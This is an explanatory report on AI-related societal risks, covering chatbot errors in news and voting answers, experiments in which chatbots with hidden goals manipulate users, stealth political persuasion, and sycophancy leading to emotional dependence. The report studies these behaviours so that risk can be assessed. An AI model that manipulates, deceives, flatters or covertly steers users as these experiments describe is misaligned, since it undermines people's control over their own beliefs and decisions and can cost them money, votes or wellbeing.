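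Of the 112 items, 94 (83.9%) were substantively misleading, but only 46 (41.1%) had a substantive potential for one of the specific consequences. A platform or regulator that counted misleading items would therefore find about twice as many as one that counted items with a plausible path to harm. The 41.1% reflects what the analysts thought could happen, not how much harm occurred. Full Fact also chose the sample to illustrate types of effect, so the percentage doesn't apply to all AI content in the UK.

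There is even less evidence about whether such content changes what people do. Ten days before the midterms, Dale Leal (2026) wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that the ads' electoral impact was yet to be seen. Spending totals can't settle the question afterwards. Campaigns spend most where races are close, so comparing places with many and few AI ads would mix up the effect of the ads with everything else that makes a race close. A better test would show an AI ad in some randomly chosen areas and a conventional ad with the same message in others, then compare the votes. This would separate the added effect of using AI from the effect of advertising.

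### Chatbots that answer news questions wrongly

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC organised the largest study of chatbots and news, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions from real audiences, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and "editorialization", meaning views that the assistant added to a broadcaster's reporting.

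The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common problem was sourcing, such as a link that didn't support the claim. Significant problems with accuracy affected 20% of the answers, so it is wrong to quote the 45% figure as the share that were false, as people often do. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, about twice the rate of any other assistant, and nearly all of the gap was due to sourcing. The questions included a request to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which ordinary users seldom make and which may have produced extra sourcing errors. The journalists also worked for organisations that compete with chatbots for readers.

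The assistants were least reliable on fast-moving stories, when people are most likely to want an update. Leaving sourcing aside, 47% of answers about the number of deaths in the Myanmar earthquake had significant problems, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The assistants refused to answer only 0.5% of questions, down from 3% in an earlier BBC study.

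On the BBC's own questions, at least, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between the two studies. Other tests gave mixed results. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of its tests in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). A year later, NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots with 30 questions based on recent Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots did surprisingly well, but that some of the AI summaries above search results called for more caution. The summaries may matter more because far more people see them. About 10% of Americans get news from chatbots, while 60% read AI summaries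 of search results, according to surveys cited in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026).

### Chatbots that answer voting questions wrongly

Voting questions offer a clearer path to harm, since answers can be checked against official sources and a wrong answer can keep someone from voting. CBS News reported that four of five chatbots tested in early 2024 wrongly said Nevada voters could not register in the last weeks before an election, although the state has allowed election-day registration since 2019.

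Two studies before the 2026 midterms seem to disagree about how much AI answers to election questions have improved. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) asked ChatGPT and Google's AI search common questions about registration, dates and candidates. In autumn 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained a factual error. In January and February 2026, neither tool made any factual errors. But de la Fuente and colleagues, at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested six chatbots in June and found that 12% of the English answers to ordinary voter questions were outdated or inaccurate. Meta's chatbot twice gave the wrong date for election day.

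The two results are compatible because the tests differed. States United's second round covered three states and checked individual factual claims. The institute chose ten states with recent legal changes, lawsuits or controversies, wrote more than half of its questions about each state's own rules, and included weaker models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave an accurate and complete answer 89% of the time, compared with 61% for Meta's Muse Spark.

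Both studies found that a true answer can still leave out information a voter needs. In the States United study, ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election site in only 39.4% of its answers, and it left out candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor. De la Fuente and colleagues classed a further 16% of the English answers as incomplete. They say that 12% could have misled voters, which seems low because they counted an answer as incomplete if a voter who followed it could miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected. Only 55% of the Spanish answers were accurate and complete, compared with 71% in English, so the risk is greater for Spanish-speaking voters, who may also have fewer other places to ask.

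The chatbots did much better when a question contained a false claim about fraud or rigged machines. All six refuted most such claims in English, and none endorsed more than 4% of them. A chatbot may therefore be a better source than a social media feed for someone who half believes a conspiracy theory. Unlike the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, neither study had a control group that looked up the same questions without AI, so neither can estimate marginal risk.

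Propagandists can also get chatbots to repeat false claims by publishing enough pages on a topic where reliable information is scarce. NPR notes that at least one pro-Kremlin site has used generative AI to publish more articles.

### The liar's dividend and general distrust

Fake content can do harm even when nobody believes it. Once people know that a model can fake a recording, a politician caught on a real one can call it fake, a benefit known as the liar's dividend. Ferrara adds that audiences may reasonably become suspicious of everything, so that courts, newsrooms and businesses have to spend more to establish what happened.

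In *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno used five survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults to test whether politicians gain support by falsely dismissing real scandals as misinformation. Participants learned about a real scandal involving a politician. Some then read a false denial from the politician, while others read an apology or were shown no response. The false denial raised support for the politician and worked better than apologising or staying silent. It worked against written reports but largely failed against video. The denials didn't lower people's general trust in the media.

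The result for video was reassuring, but it may no longer hold. The experiments took place before convincing AI video became cheap and common, and people who have since seen many fakes may be more likely to believe the same denial. Repeating the study with current audiences would test whether video still protects against false denials.

In *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick studied whether deepfakes contribute to wider distrust. They showed versions of a fake video of Barack Obama to about 2,000 people in the UK. The video was more likely to leave people uncertain than to fool them, and the uncertainty lowered their trust in news on social media. It's debatable whether this is a harm, because it's sensible to lose trust in an unreliable feed but a loss to stop trusting accurate reports. The experiment can't show which of these happens outside the laboratory.

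Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, found that most chatbots they tested couldn't identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when the same chatbot had made them. Errors in chatbot answers can also reduce trust in news sources. In BBC research published alongside the broadcasters' study, 42% of UK adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained mistakes.

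### The argument that the fears are overblown

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that generative AI will have little effect on misinformation. They think more false content won't matter much because there is already more than anyone can read, and most people see very little of it. The small minority who consume a lot of it do so because it suits their existing views, and they could already find it easily. Better quality won't matter much either, since crude fakes already work on people who want to believe them. Simon and his colleagues also doubt that personalised messages would persuade many more people, or that most of those messages would reach their targets.

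The record so far mostly supports them on deliberate campaigns. The 2024 operations produced plenty of content but reached hardly any readers, and the 2026 advertisers spent heavily to reach an audience. Cheap video is a harder test because volume can substitute for an audience. Suppose that each video has a one in 10,000 chance of spreading widely because a platform's algorithm happens to favour it. Someone who makes ten videos will almost certainly fail, but someone who makes 10,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. However, people's attention doesn't grow with the supply of videos, so if everyone posts a thousand times as much, each video's chances fall. Still, FiftyPlusOne describes how Spencer Pratt, who ran for mayor of Los Angeles in 2026, became prominent partly through widely shared AI videos, many made by fans. Those videos were often comic-book fantasies,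 so although they show that cheap video can find an audience, they aren't evidence that it can deceive people.

Automated accounts weaken the argument only if they can reach real people. When they reply to one another, they produce more content and make it appear to be spreading. They would be more dangerous if they could join existing communities and hold believable conversations for months, or manipulate a platform's algorithm into recommending their posts. The invented Iranian journalists suggest that operators are looking for ways to reach real people.

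The argument doesn't apply to chatbots used as news sources, because it assumes that misinformation has to reach people who want it. Someone who asks a chatbot when to register to vote wants the truth and receives the error immediately. As more people rely on chatbots for information, the only protections left are the accuracy of the answer and whatever leads the user to check it. Just over a third of UK adults told the BBC that they completely trust AI to summarise information accurately, so many may not check. An optimist could fairly reply that the answers are getting better and that chatbots refute most conspiracy theories. If so, their growing use might leave the public better informed overall, even while some people lose their votes because of errors.

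### The bottleneck and the least-known steps

The main obstacle for deliberate campaigns is getting real people to see the content. An assessor who wants early warning should therefore watch for operations that gain an audience through real news outlets, popular accounts or paid advertising, and worry less about how many fakes a model can produce. When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, the user almost certainly sees it, so the harm depends mainly on whether they believe it and act on it before anyone corrects it.

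In both cases, the action step has the least direct evidence, and this uncertainty outweighs any precision in the earlier steps. Suppose a million voters each ask a chatbot one question, and 12% of the answers, or 120,000, could mislead them. If one in ten of those answers led someone to lose their vote, 12,000 people would be affected, compared with 120 if the rate were one in a thousand. The chatbot tests don't measure this rate. Election offices could help estimate it by asking people they turn away where they got their information.

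Damage to institutions is easier to observe but very hard to attribute. Larry Norden of the Brennan Center told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that election officials increasingly face threats of violence because of misinformation, and that AI plays a part. Yet false claims about the vote gained less traction after the 2026 midterms than in 2020, according to Truthdig's *Election Denialism Is Losing Steam, But It's Not Dead Yet* (2026), even though AI tools had become far better and more common. This suggests that more synthetic content doesn't automatically reduce trust in elections, but the evidence is weak because a midterm differs from a presidential election and much depends on whether prominent politicians dispute the result.

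## Persuasion and manipulation by chatbots

A chatbot can mislead someone with one wrong answer. It can also argue with them for ten minutes, reply to each objection and try another argument when the first one fails. In experiments, conversations like this have changed more minds than campaign advertisements. To judge the risk outside experiments, an assessor has to separate honest argument from manipulation, then estimate how many people would have such a conversation.

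### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion as any influence on a belief or action that a person could at least in theory resist. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to weaken people's control over their own decisions. Deception is manipulation that instils a false belief.

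Suppose a company tells the chatbot in its savings app to promote a risky fund. The chatbot uses rational persuasion if it sets out the fund's past gains and losses and explains why a young saver might accept the risk. It uses deception if it claims that the offer closes tonight when there is no deadline. It uses manipulation if it makes a father feel guilty about his children's future until he agrees to invest, which it may do without saying anything false. Real conversations often mix these methods. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites good medical evidence for exercise and also shames the client about his body.

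Manipulation causes process harm even when it fails, because it tries to get around a person's judgement. Outcome harm is what the person loses by acting on the new belief. Honest argument can also lead to outcome harm, for example when someone follows sound advice to give a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. An assessor can look for process harm in transcripts, but needs data on what people later believed and did to find outcome harm.

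El-Sayed and colleagues think chatbots change the risk because a chatbot can adjust its approach to each reply, a long exchange lets it influence the user in steps too small to notice, and no human reviews most of the conversations.

### Google DeepMind's experiments

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of harm for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They ran nine experiments on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Participants first used a scale from 0 to 100 to rate a policy, divide a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or choose between two invented food supplements, depending on the topic.

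The researchers then split the participants into three groups of roughly equal size. In the "explicit steering" group, people chatted with a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative techniques. In the "non-explicit steering" group, the model also had a hidden goal, but its instructions didn't mention those techniques and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. The control group instead read cards that also favoured one side, so the experiment measured what a conversation adds to one-sided reading.

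Afterwards, the researchers counted the participants who had changed sides, and those already leaning the model's way who had moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. They also offered participants the chance to sign a petition, ask to see an adviser, or give up part of their bonus for a donation, an investment or a trial of the supplement. The charities and products were fictitious, which the researchers disclosed at the end.

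The table gives odds ratios relative to the card group, where 1 means no difference. In finance, for example, 65% of people whose starting view opposed the model's goal changed sides under explicit steering, compared with 35% in the card group, an odds ratio of 3.44.

| Outcome | Steering | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides | Explicit | 2.10 | 3.44 | 1.42 |
| | Non-explicit | 1.83 | 3.05 | 0.79 |
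| Strengthened an existing view | Explicit | 1.46 | 4.76 | 1.04 |
| | Non-explicit | 1.39 | 3.53 | 0.73 |
| Signed a petition or asked for an adviser | Explicit | 1.34 | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| | Non-explicit | 1.25 | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| Gave up bonus money | Explicit | 1.25 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| | Non-explicit | 1.25 | 1.38 | 1.02 |

Participants' beliefs changed more than their behaviour. The only clear effects on behaviour were on petitions, in the public policy topic, and on investing the bonus, in the finance topic. In health, the model without explicit steering strengthened people's preferences less than the cards did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safeguards on health topics made it less engaging, and participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable there. The health cards were also unusually convincing, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users.

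The researchers also measured propensity, or how often the model attempted manipulation. They had a language model search the policy conversations for eight cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of responses under explicit steering and in 8.8% without it. Yet the two versions didn't differ significantly in how many people they persuaded on public policy, so propensity was a poor guide to efficacy, the rate at which attempts succeed.

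People were less likely to move towards the model's side in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely where it maligned another group or cast doubt on their sources of information. These correlations are weak, and causation could run in either direction, since a model may appeal to guilt because the user is already resisting.

The efficacy figures also include people who were convinced by good arguments, so they don't show how much of the change manipulation caused. Because the researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, the mismatch between propensity and efficacy may not hold elsewhere. In health, explicit steering did change more minds than non-explicit steering.

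Results from one country may not apply to another. Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more willing to act on health and policy, even though their existing views strengthened less.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest set of experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They assigned 76,977 UK adults to conversations involving 19 language models and 707 political issues, and measured agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. Talking to a model moved opinion 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message that a model had written.

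Larger models were modestly more persuasive, with a gain of about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training. Later training made more difference. Two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size, released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also built a "reward model" to predict which of at least 12 candidate replies would shift a participant's opinion most, and had the chatbot send that one. This raised the effect of a small downloadable model from about 6 points to 9, enough to match or beat the older GPT-4o. Risk assessors therefore can't assume that only companies with the largest models can build a persuasive chatbot.

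Personal information added less than half a point on average. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found a larger benefit from matching messages to psychological profiles, so the question remains open. Hackenburg and colleagues also gave their models limited data, such as age, party and a short statement of opinion, which is much less than an assistant might learn over years of use.

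The most effective instruction, to use plenty of facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. It also made the most persuasive models less accurate. With this instruction, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points, and almost 30% of the claims in such conversations were inaccurate.

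The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but didn't change more minds. More likely, people are persuaded by the number of claims, and a model that makes many claims in a short time gets more of them wrong. Tests could miss this kind of conversation. One full of made-up statistics fits El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulation because it misrepresents information, but it could contain none of the eight cues that Akbulut and colleagues counted.

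Later work suggests that telling a chatbot to use facts is not always the best way to make it persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people in two experiments on immigration and the minimum wage. The instruction to use facts made Claude and Grok more persuasive, but GPT-5 shifted support by 11 percentage points with it and by 20 without it. An assessor who tried only one set of instructions could badly underestimate how persuasive a model can be.

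The same study compared chatbots with campaign advertising. Chatbot conversations raised support for letting illegal immigrants qualify for cheaper tuition at state colleges by 20 points, compared with 13.5 points for a short video by a human advocate. An earlier study by some of the same researchers had found no such advantage. The newest models in the 2026 paper, from late 2025, persuaded about as well as those released a few months earlier, so their persuasiveness didn't jump along with their other abilities. However, this comparison is rough because the two experiments recruited people with different starting views.

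Changing an opinion is also different from getting someone to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models asked UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, the conversations raised signing by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points compared with a chat about a neutral topic. These effects are much larger than the petition effects in the Google DeepMind study, probably because these models asked for the signature directly.

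The chatbot versions that changed the most opinions did not win the most signatures. The instruction to use facts was among the best for changing opinions and the worst for getting people to sign, although it still raised signing by 16 points. All eight strategies had fairly similar effects on signing, so a modest link between opinion and action would have been hard to detect. The increase in signing came mainly from people who already supported the cause. Campaigns may therefore find chatbots more useful for mobilising supporters than for converting opponents.

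### Effects on voters, and how long they last

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran experiments around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. They randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. More than 5,800 people took part, and another 500 discussed a local US ballot measure, according to Argyle's commentary *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* (2025). Another commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), describes the American conversations as three rounds of messages with a model that was supposed to stay respectful and factual.

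Preferences shifted more than they typically do after video advertisements. The models made less accurate claims for right-leaning candidates than for left-leaning ones, even though they were instructed to be factual. Nature Asia (2025) cautions that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effects would appear in a real campaign.

Part of a chatbot's effect on opinion lasts for weeks. About a third of the shift in the study by Lin and colleagues remained weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* by Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), 57% of the effect remained after five weeks. The effect of a video of a teacher making the same case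 faded at almost exactly the same rate, so the fading isn't specific to chatbots.

### From a study to an election

In a 2025 paper, Chen and colleagues divide persuasion into two steps, since voters must receive a message before they can accept it. Most experiments measure only acceptance, because the researchers pay people to receive the message. When Chen and colleagues added the cost of getting voters' attention, they estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. But campaigns could expand advertising far more easily than they could find more people willing to chat.

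An assessor can extend the two steps into a rough formula:

Shift among all voters = share within reach × share who discuss the election × shift among them × share that lasts × share that rivals don't cancel

All the numbers below are invented. In the first case, a campaign runs the chatbot. In the second, the company behind a popular assistant makes it favour a candidate.

| | Campaign chatbot | Steered assistant |
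|---|---|---|
| Voters within reach | 20% | 50% |
| Of those, share who discuss the election with it | 5% | 20% |
| Shift in support among them | 10 points | 10 points |
| Share of the shift left on election day | 40% | 40% |
| Share that rivals don't cancel | 50% | 100% |
| Shift among all voters | 0.02 points | 0.4 points |

In an election with 10 million voters, the campaign would gain 2,000 votes and the steered assistant would gain 40,000 for its candidate. If those voters switched directly from one candidate to the other, each would change the margin by two votes. The assistant would then move the margin by 0.8 points, which could decide a close election.

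The 10 points must mean that an extra one in ten participants would support the candidate. This differs from an average move of 10 points on an agreement scale, as in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, because many people could become slightly less hostile to a candidate without any of them switching their support to that candidate.

People who agree to talk to a campaign's chatbot probably already like the campaign, so there are fewer minds to change. A campaign can reduce how much the persuasive effect fades before the vote by waiting until the last week. Rivals can run chatbots too, and if both sides' chatbots are equally persuasive, the election result may not change. But the process harm would remain, because two manipulative campaigns mislead more people than one.

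### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

There has been at least one crude attempt to make an assistant push a political message. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, where users could hardly miss them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a subtler approach in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

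Researchers built a chatbot service with the usual features and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly gave some participants a version that argued against the participant's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. This version was supposed to raise the subject only when it fit naturally into the conversation. The other participants kept the unmodified chatbot for the next eight weeks, and at the end some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the same subject.

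A single conversation with the chatbot moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's views are spread). It also shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points in the direction the chatbot argued. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and support by 1 percentage point, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to 3.7.

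Velez and colleagues emphasise how rarely the subject came up. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen it mentioned. They then added an economics story to the daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40% of the group still never encountered the subject.

The gap is only partly due to people not seeing a mention. If the whole effect came from the 60% who saw one, it would average about 0.057 standard deviations among them, only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The subtlety of the mentions seems to have reduced the effect more. The chatbot could mention the subject only in passing and at most once in a relevant session, and another model removed some insertions that sounded forced. A company could make its chatbot argue more forcefully, but users and journalists would be more likely to notice.

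The small effect would still matter if it were real and the assistant had enough users. A 1-point shift among half of all voters would move the whole electorate by half a point, about the same as the hypothetical result for the steered assistant. But the interval includes zero, and the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week.

### Whether paid participants exaggerate the danger

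Sceptics argue that participants in persuasion experiments are attentive because they are paid to be, and that at home they could close the chat or do something else. Hackenburg and colleagues accept much of this argument in both papers, and call engagement a critical bottleneck in the earlier one.

People already talk to chatbots willingly and at length. Participants in the 2025 experiments could collect their fee after two turns, but their conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Many people also use chatbots every week, some for news.

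For now, the evidence on political persuasion favours the sceptics. Continuing a conversation that a researcher has set up is different from starting one. The group exposed to hidden persuasion had 92,308 sessions with its chatbot, but few gave it a chance to bring up basic income, even though Velez and colleagues chose the topic partly because it relates to everyday worries about work and money.

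The sceptics' argument is weaker for a voter who asks a chatbot which candidate to choose. She started the conversation, may be undecided, and will probably read the answer closely, so experimental results may describe her fairly well. If the model leans slightly to one side, it will push everyone who asks toward that side, whether or not its developer intended that.

The argument that the effects of persuasion fade or cancel out is especially weak for purchases. People ask about savings or supplements because they have a decision to make, and they may act within minutes, before the effect can fade. Suppose a savings app has a million customers, and 10% of them ask its chatbot which fund to buy. If steering leads an extra 20 in every 100 of them to choose a fund that costs $100 more a year in fees, 20,000 customers together lose $2 million a year. A rival app that steers people to its own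 expensive fund adds to this loss, whereas an opposing campaign in an election might cancel the first campaign's effect.

Those numbers are also invented, and the Google DeepMind study supports them only loosely. Most of its large effects in finance involved hypothetical money. When participants could invest a real bonus, 62% did so after explicit steering, compared with 52% in the card group. Human advisers on commission also steer customers towards expensive funds, so some of this risk exists without chatbots. A savings company could measure the marginal risk directly by removing the sales instruction for a random group of customers and comparing what they buy.

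## Emotional dependence and sexual deepfakes

Researchers gave the chatbots in the persuasion experiments a goal, but a chatbot can also harm someone without one, for instance by repeatedly agreeing with a lonely or confused person. Few users are seriously harmed this way, but more than a billion people use chatbots, so even a very low rate can mean thousands of cases. Sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake sexual images of real people, are a societal risk because one person with one tool can make images of a whole school class, including people who have never used AI.

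### From flattery to dependence

Developers usually finish training a chatbot by adjusting the model to produce more of the replies people prefer, based on comparisons by paid raters or thumbs-up clicks from users. People often like to hear that they are right, so this training can make the model sycophantic, meaning that it flatters users and agrees with them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it made the model too sycophantic.

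Several more steps lie between this training and serious harm, and the evidence for the later ones is weaker.

| Step | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Training for approval produces a flattering chatbot | Tests of models; the withdrawn update |
| Users trust it more and come back | Experiments, partly on what people say they would do |
| Long use replaces some contact with other people | Correlations and a few trials |
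| The chatbot confirms a delusion or a hopeless thought | Conversations quoted in lawsuits; developers' tests |
| The user has a crisis that would not otherwise have happened | Allegations in court |

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested the early steps by giving people flattering or more critical replies about a conflict with someone else. In one experiment, flattery raised people's ratings of how right they had been by about 2.1 points and lowered their willingness to repair the conflict by about 1.4 points. In another, the effects were about 1 point and half a point. People also rated the flattering replies as better and said they were more likely to use the chatbot again. Flattery increased this likelihood less when the chatbot had a more humanlike style, contrary to the common assumption that warmth and flattery reinforce each other.

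A developer that trains a model on approval will therefore tend to make it more flattering, even if nobody at the company wants users to become dependent. But users saying they would return to a chatbot is weak evidence that they would give up friends for it.

### How many users show signs of distress

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which estimates what share of the company's weekly users showed signs of three problems. The table converts these shares into numbers of people, using the total of 800 million users in eWeek's *OpenAI Updates ChatGPT to Better Respond to Mental Health Crises* and the 1.2 billion that OpenAI reported in September 2026. The last column assumes the rates haven't changed, which nobody outside the company can check.

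| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Of 800 million | Of 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

Adding up the rows would count some people more than once, since one person can show several signs. The estimates could also be far from the true rates because the conditions are rare. Suppose 500 in every million users are planning suicide, and a detector finds 400 of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else. It would flag about 1,400 people per million, or 0.14%, when the true share is 0.05%. OpenAI warns about false positives of this kind but gives no error rates for its detector. A detector that missed more people and raised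 fewer false alarms could underestimate the share instead.

These are also counts of people in difficulty, not of people ChatGPT has harmed. Many would have been in distress anyway, and ChatGPT may have helped some of them. Whether it made things worse depends partly on its replies. OpenAI estimated that its October update led to 65% fewer replies that fell short of its standards in conversations about suicide, and about 80% fewer in those showing emotional reliance. In deliberately difficult test conversations about reliance, the share of acceptable replies rose from 50% to 97%.

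OpenAI wrote the standards behind these results, and the clinicians who rated the replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI also named long conversations as a weakness of its safeguards. This matters because dependence develops through long use. The company has since added "safety summaries" meant to help the model detect risks that build up gradually.

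### What the trials found

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. Participants received $100 for completing the study, according to a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

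People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the trial lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialised less, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting levels. The trial can't show that ChatGPT makes people lonely, because the researchers randomised the voice and the topic but participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum.

The randomised comparisons found much less. At equal amounts of use, people with either voice were 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than people who typed, on a scale from 1 to 4. Personal topics made people slightly lonelier than a free choice of topic did, but also slightly less dependent. People used the engaging voice for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text. Comparing people at equal amounts of use therefore leaves out any harm the voice does by increasing use.

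Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across the whole trial. Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes, because the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot. Participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours every night.

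*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews several studies that compared AI companions, which are chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner, with alternatives. In one, talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another, daily texting with a randomly assigned human peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a chatbot, but the human pairs had met briefly beforehand and the chatbot may have forgotten earlier conversations. In a six-week study, college students assigned a wellness-oriented companion had better well-being than those who weren't assigned one.

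These results are consistent with each other if the effect depends on what the chatbot replaces. A companion chatbot may help a student who would otherwise watch videos alone but hurt one who would otherwise text a classmate. The average effect across both students could be close to zero.

### Whether loneliness is the cause or the effect

Lonely people have a reason to seek out a chatbot, and this alone can create a strong correlation between loneliness and heavy chatbot use. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people are lonely. Half of the lonely people use a chatbot heavily, as do a tenth of the others, and the chatbot has no effect on anyone. There are then 180 heavy users, of whom 100 (56%) are lonely, compared with 100 of the 820 other people (12%). In a survey, heavy users would be more than four times as likely as the others to be lonely.

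*Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a survey of people who use companion chatbots, found that heavier users had smaller social networks, but it couldn't show whether they had withdrawn from people or had fewer friends to begin with. It found no significant direct link between session length and loneliness. People who scored high on neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and low mood, were lonelier.

Researchers can see which change comes first by following the same people over time. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained use of a companion predicts lower well-being, and that reduced contact with other people accounts for the link. This is better evidence that companions displace human contact than a single survey would provide. But a divorce or worsening depression could cause someone both to see friends less and to talk to a chatbot more. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026)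 adds that effects vary with age, attachment style and patterns of use, so a result from one group may not hold for another.

A better test would randomly vary how long people use a chatbot. Deliberately making people dependent would be unethical, but a company could remind some heavy users, chosen at random, to stop after half an hour and compare them with heavy users who get no reminder. OpenAI already reminds users to take breaks during long sessions. If it changed these reminders for a random half of users first, and asked both halves about loneliness a few months later, it could learn more about whether heavy use causes loneliness than it would from another survey of heavy users.

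### Setting benefits beside harms

People value some of the same features that could create dependence. A chatbot is available at three in the morning and will respond to the same worry many times. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) focuses mostly on dangers but acknowledges that constant availability may help people with depression or anxiety through difficult periods. The 2026 review also cites a survey of 1,060 teenagers in which 12% had used AI companions for emotional or mental health support. Some of those users might otherwise have told nobody about their problems.

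Whether the chatbot prevents more deaths than it causes depends on how often a bad reply leads to a death and how often a good reply prevents one, and nobody has measured either probability. Suppose that 5% of the 1.8 million weekly users who may be showing signs of suicidal planning, or 90,000 people, receive a bad reply and the rest receive a good one. If one in 10,000 bad replies leads to a death that would not otherwise have happened, nine people die each week. If one in 10,000 good replies prevents a death, 171 people survive each week who would otherwise have died. With 5% of replies bad, the chatbot would cause more deaths than it prevents only if a bad reply were more than 19 times as likely to cause a death as a good reply is to prevent one.

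National statistics are unlikely to show whether chatbots contribute to suicides. The world's suicide rate is roughly nine per 100,000 people a year, so about 108,000 suicides a year would occur among 1.2 billion people of average risk even if chatbots had no effect. Nine extra deaths a week would raise that number by less than half a percent.

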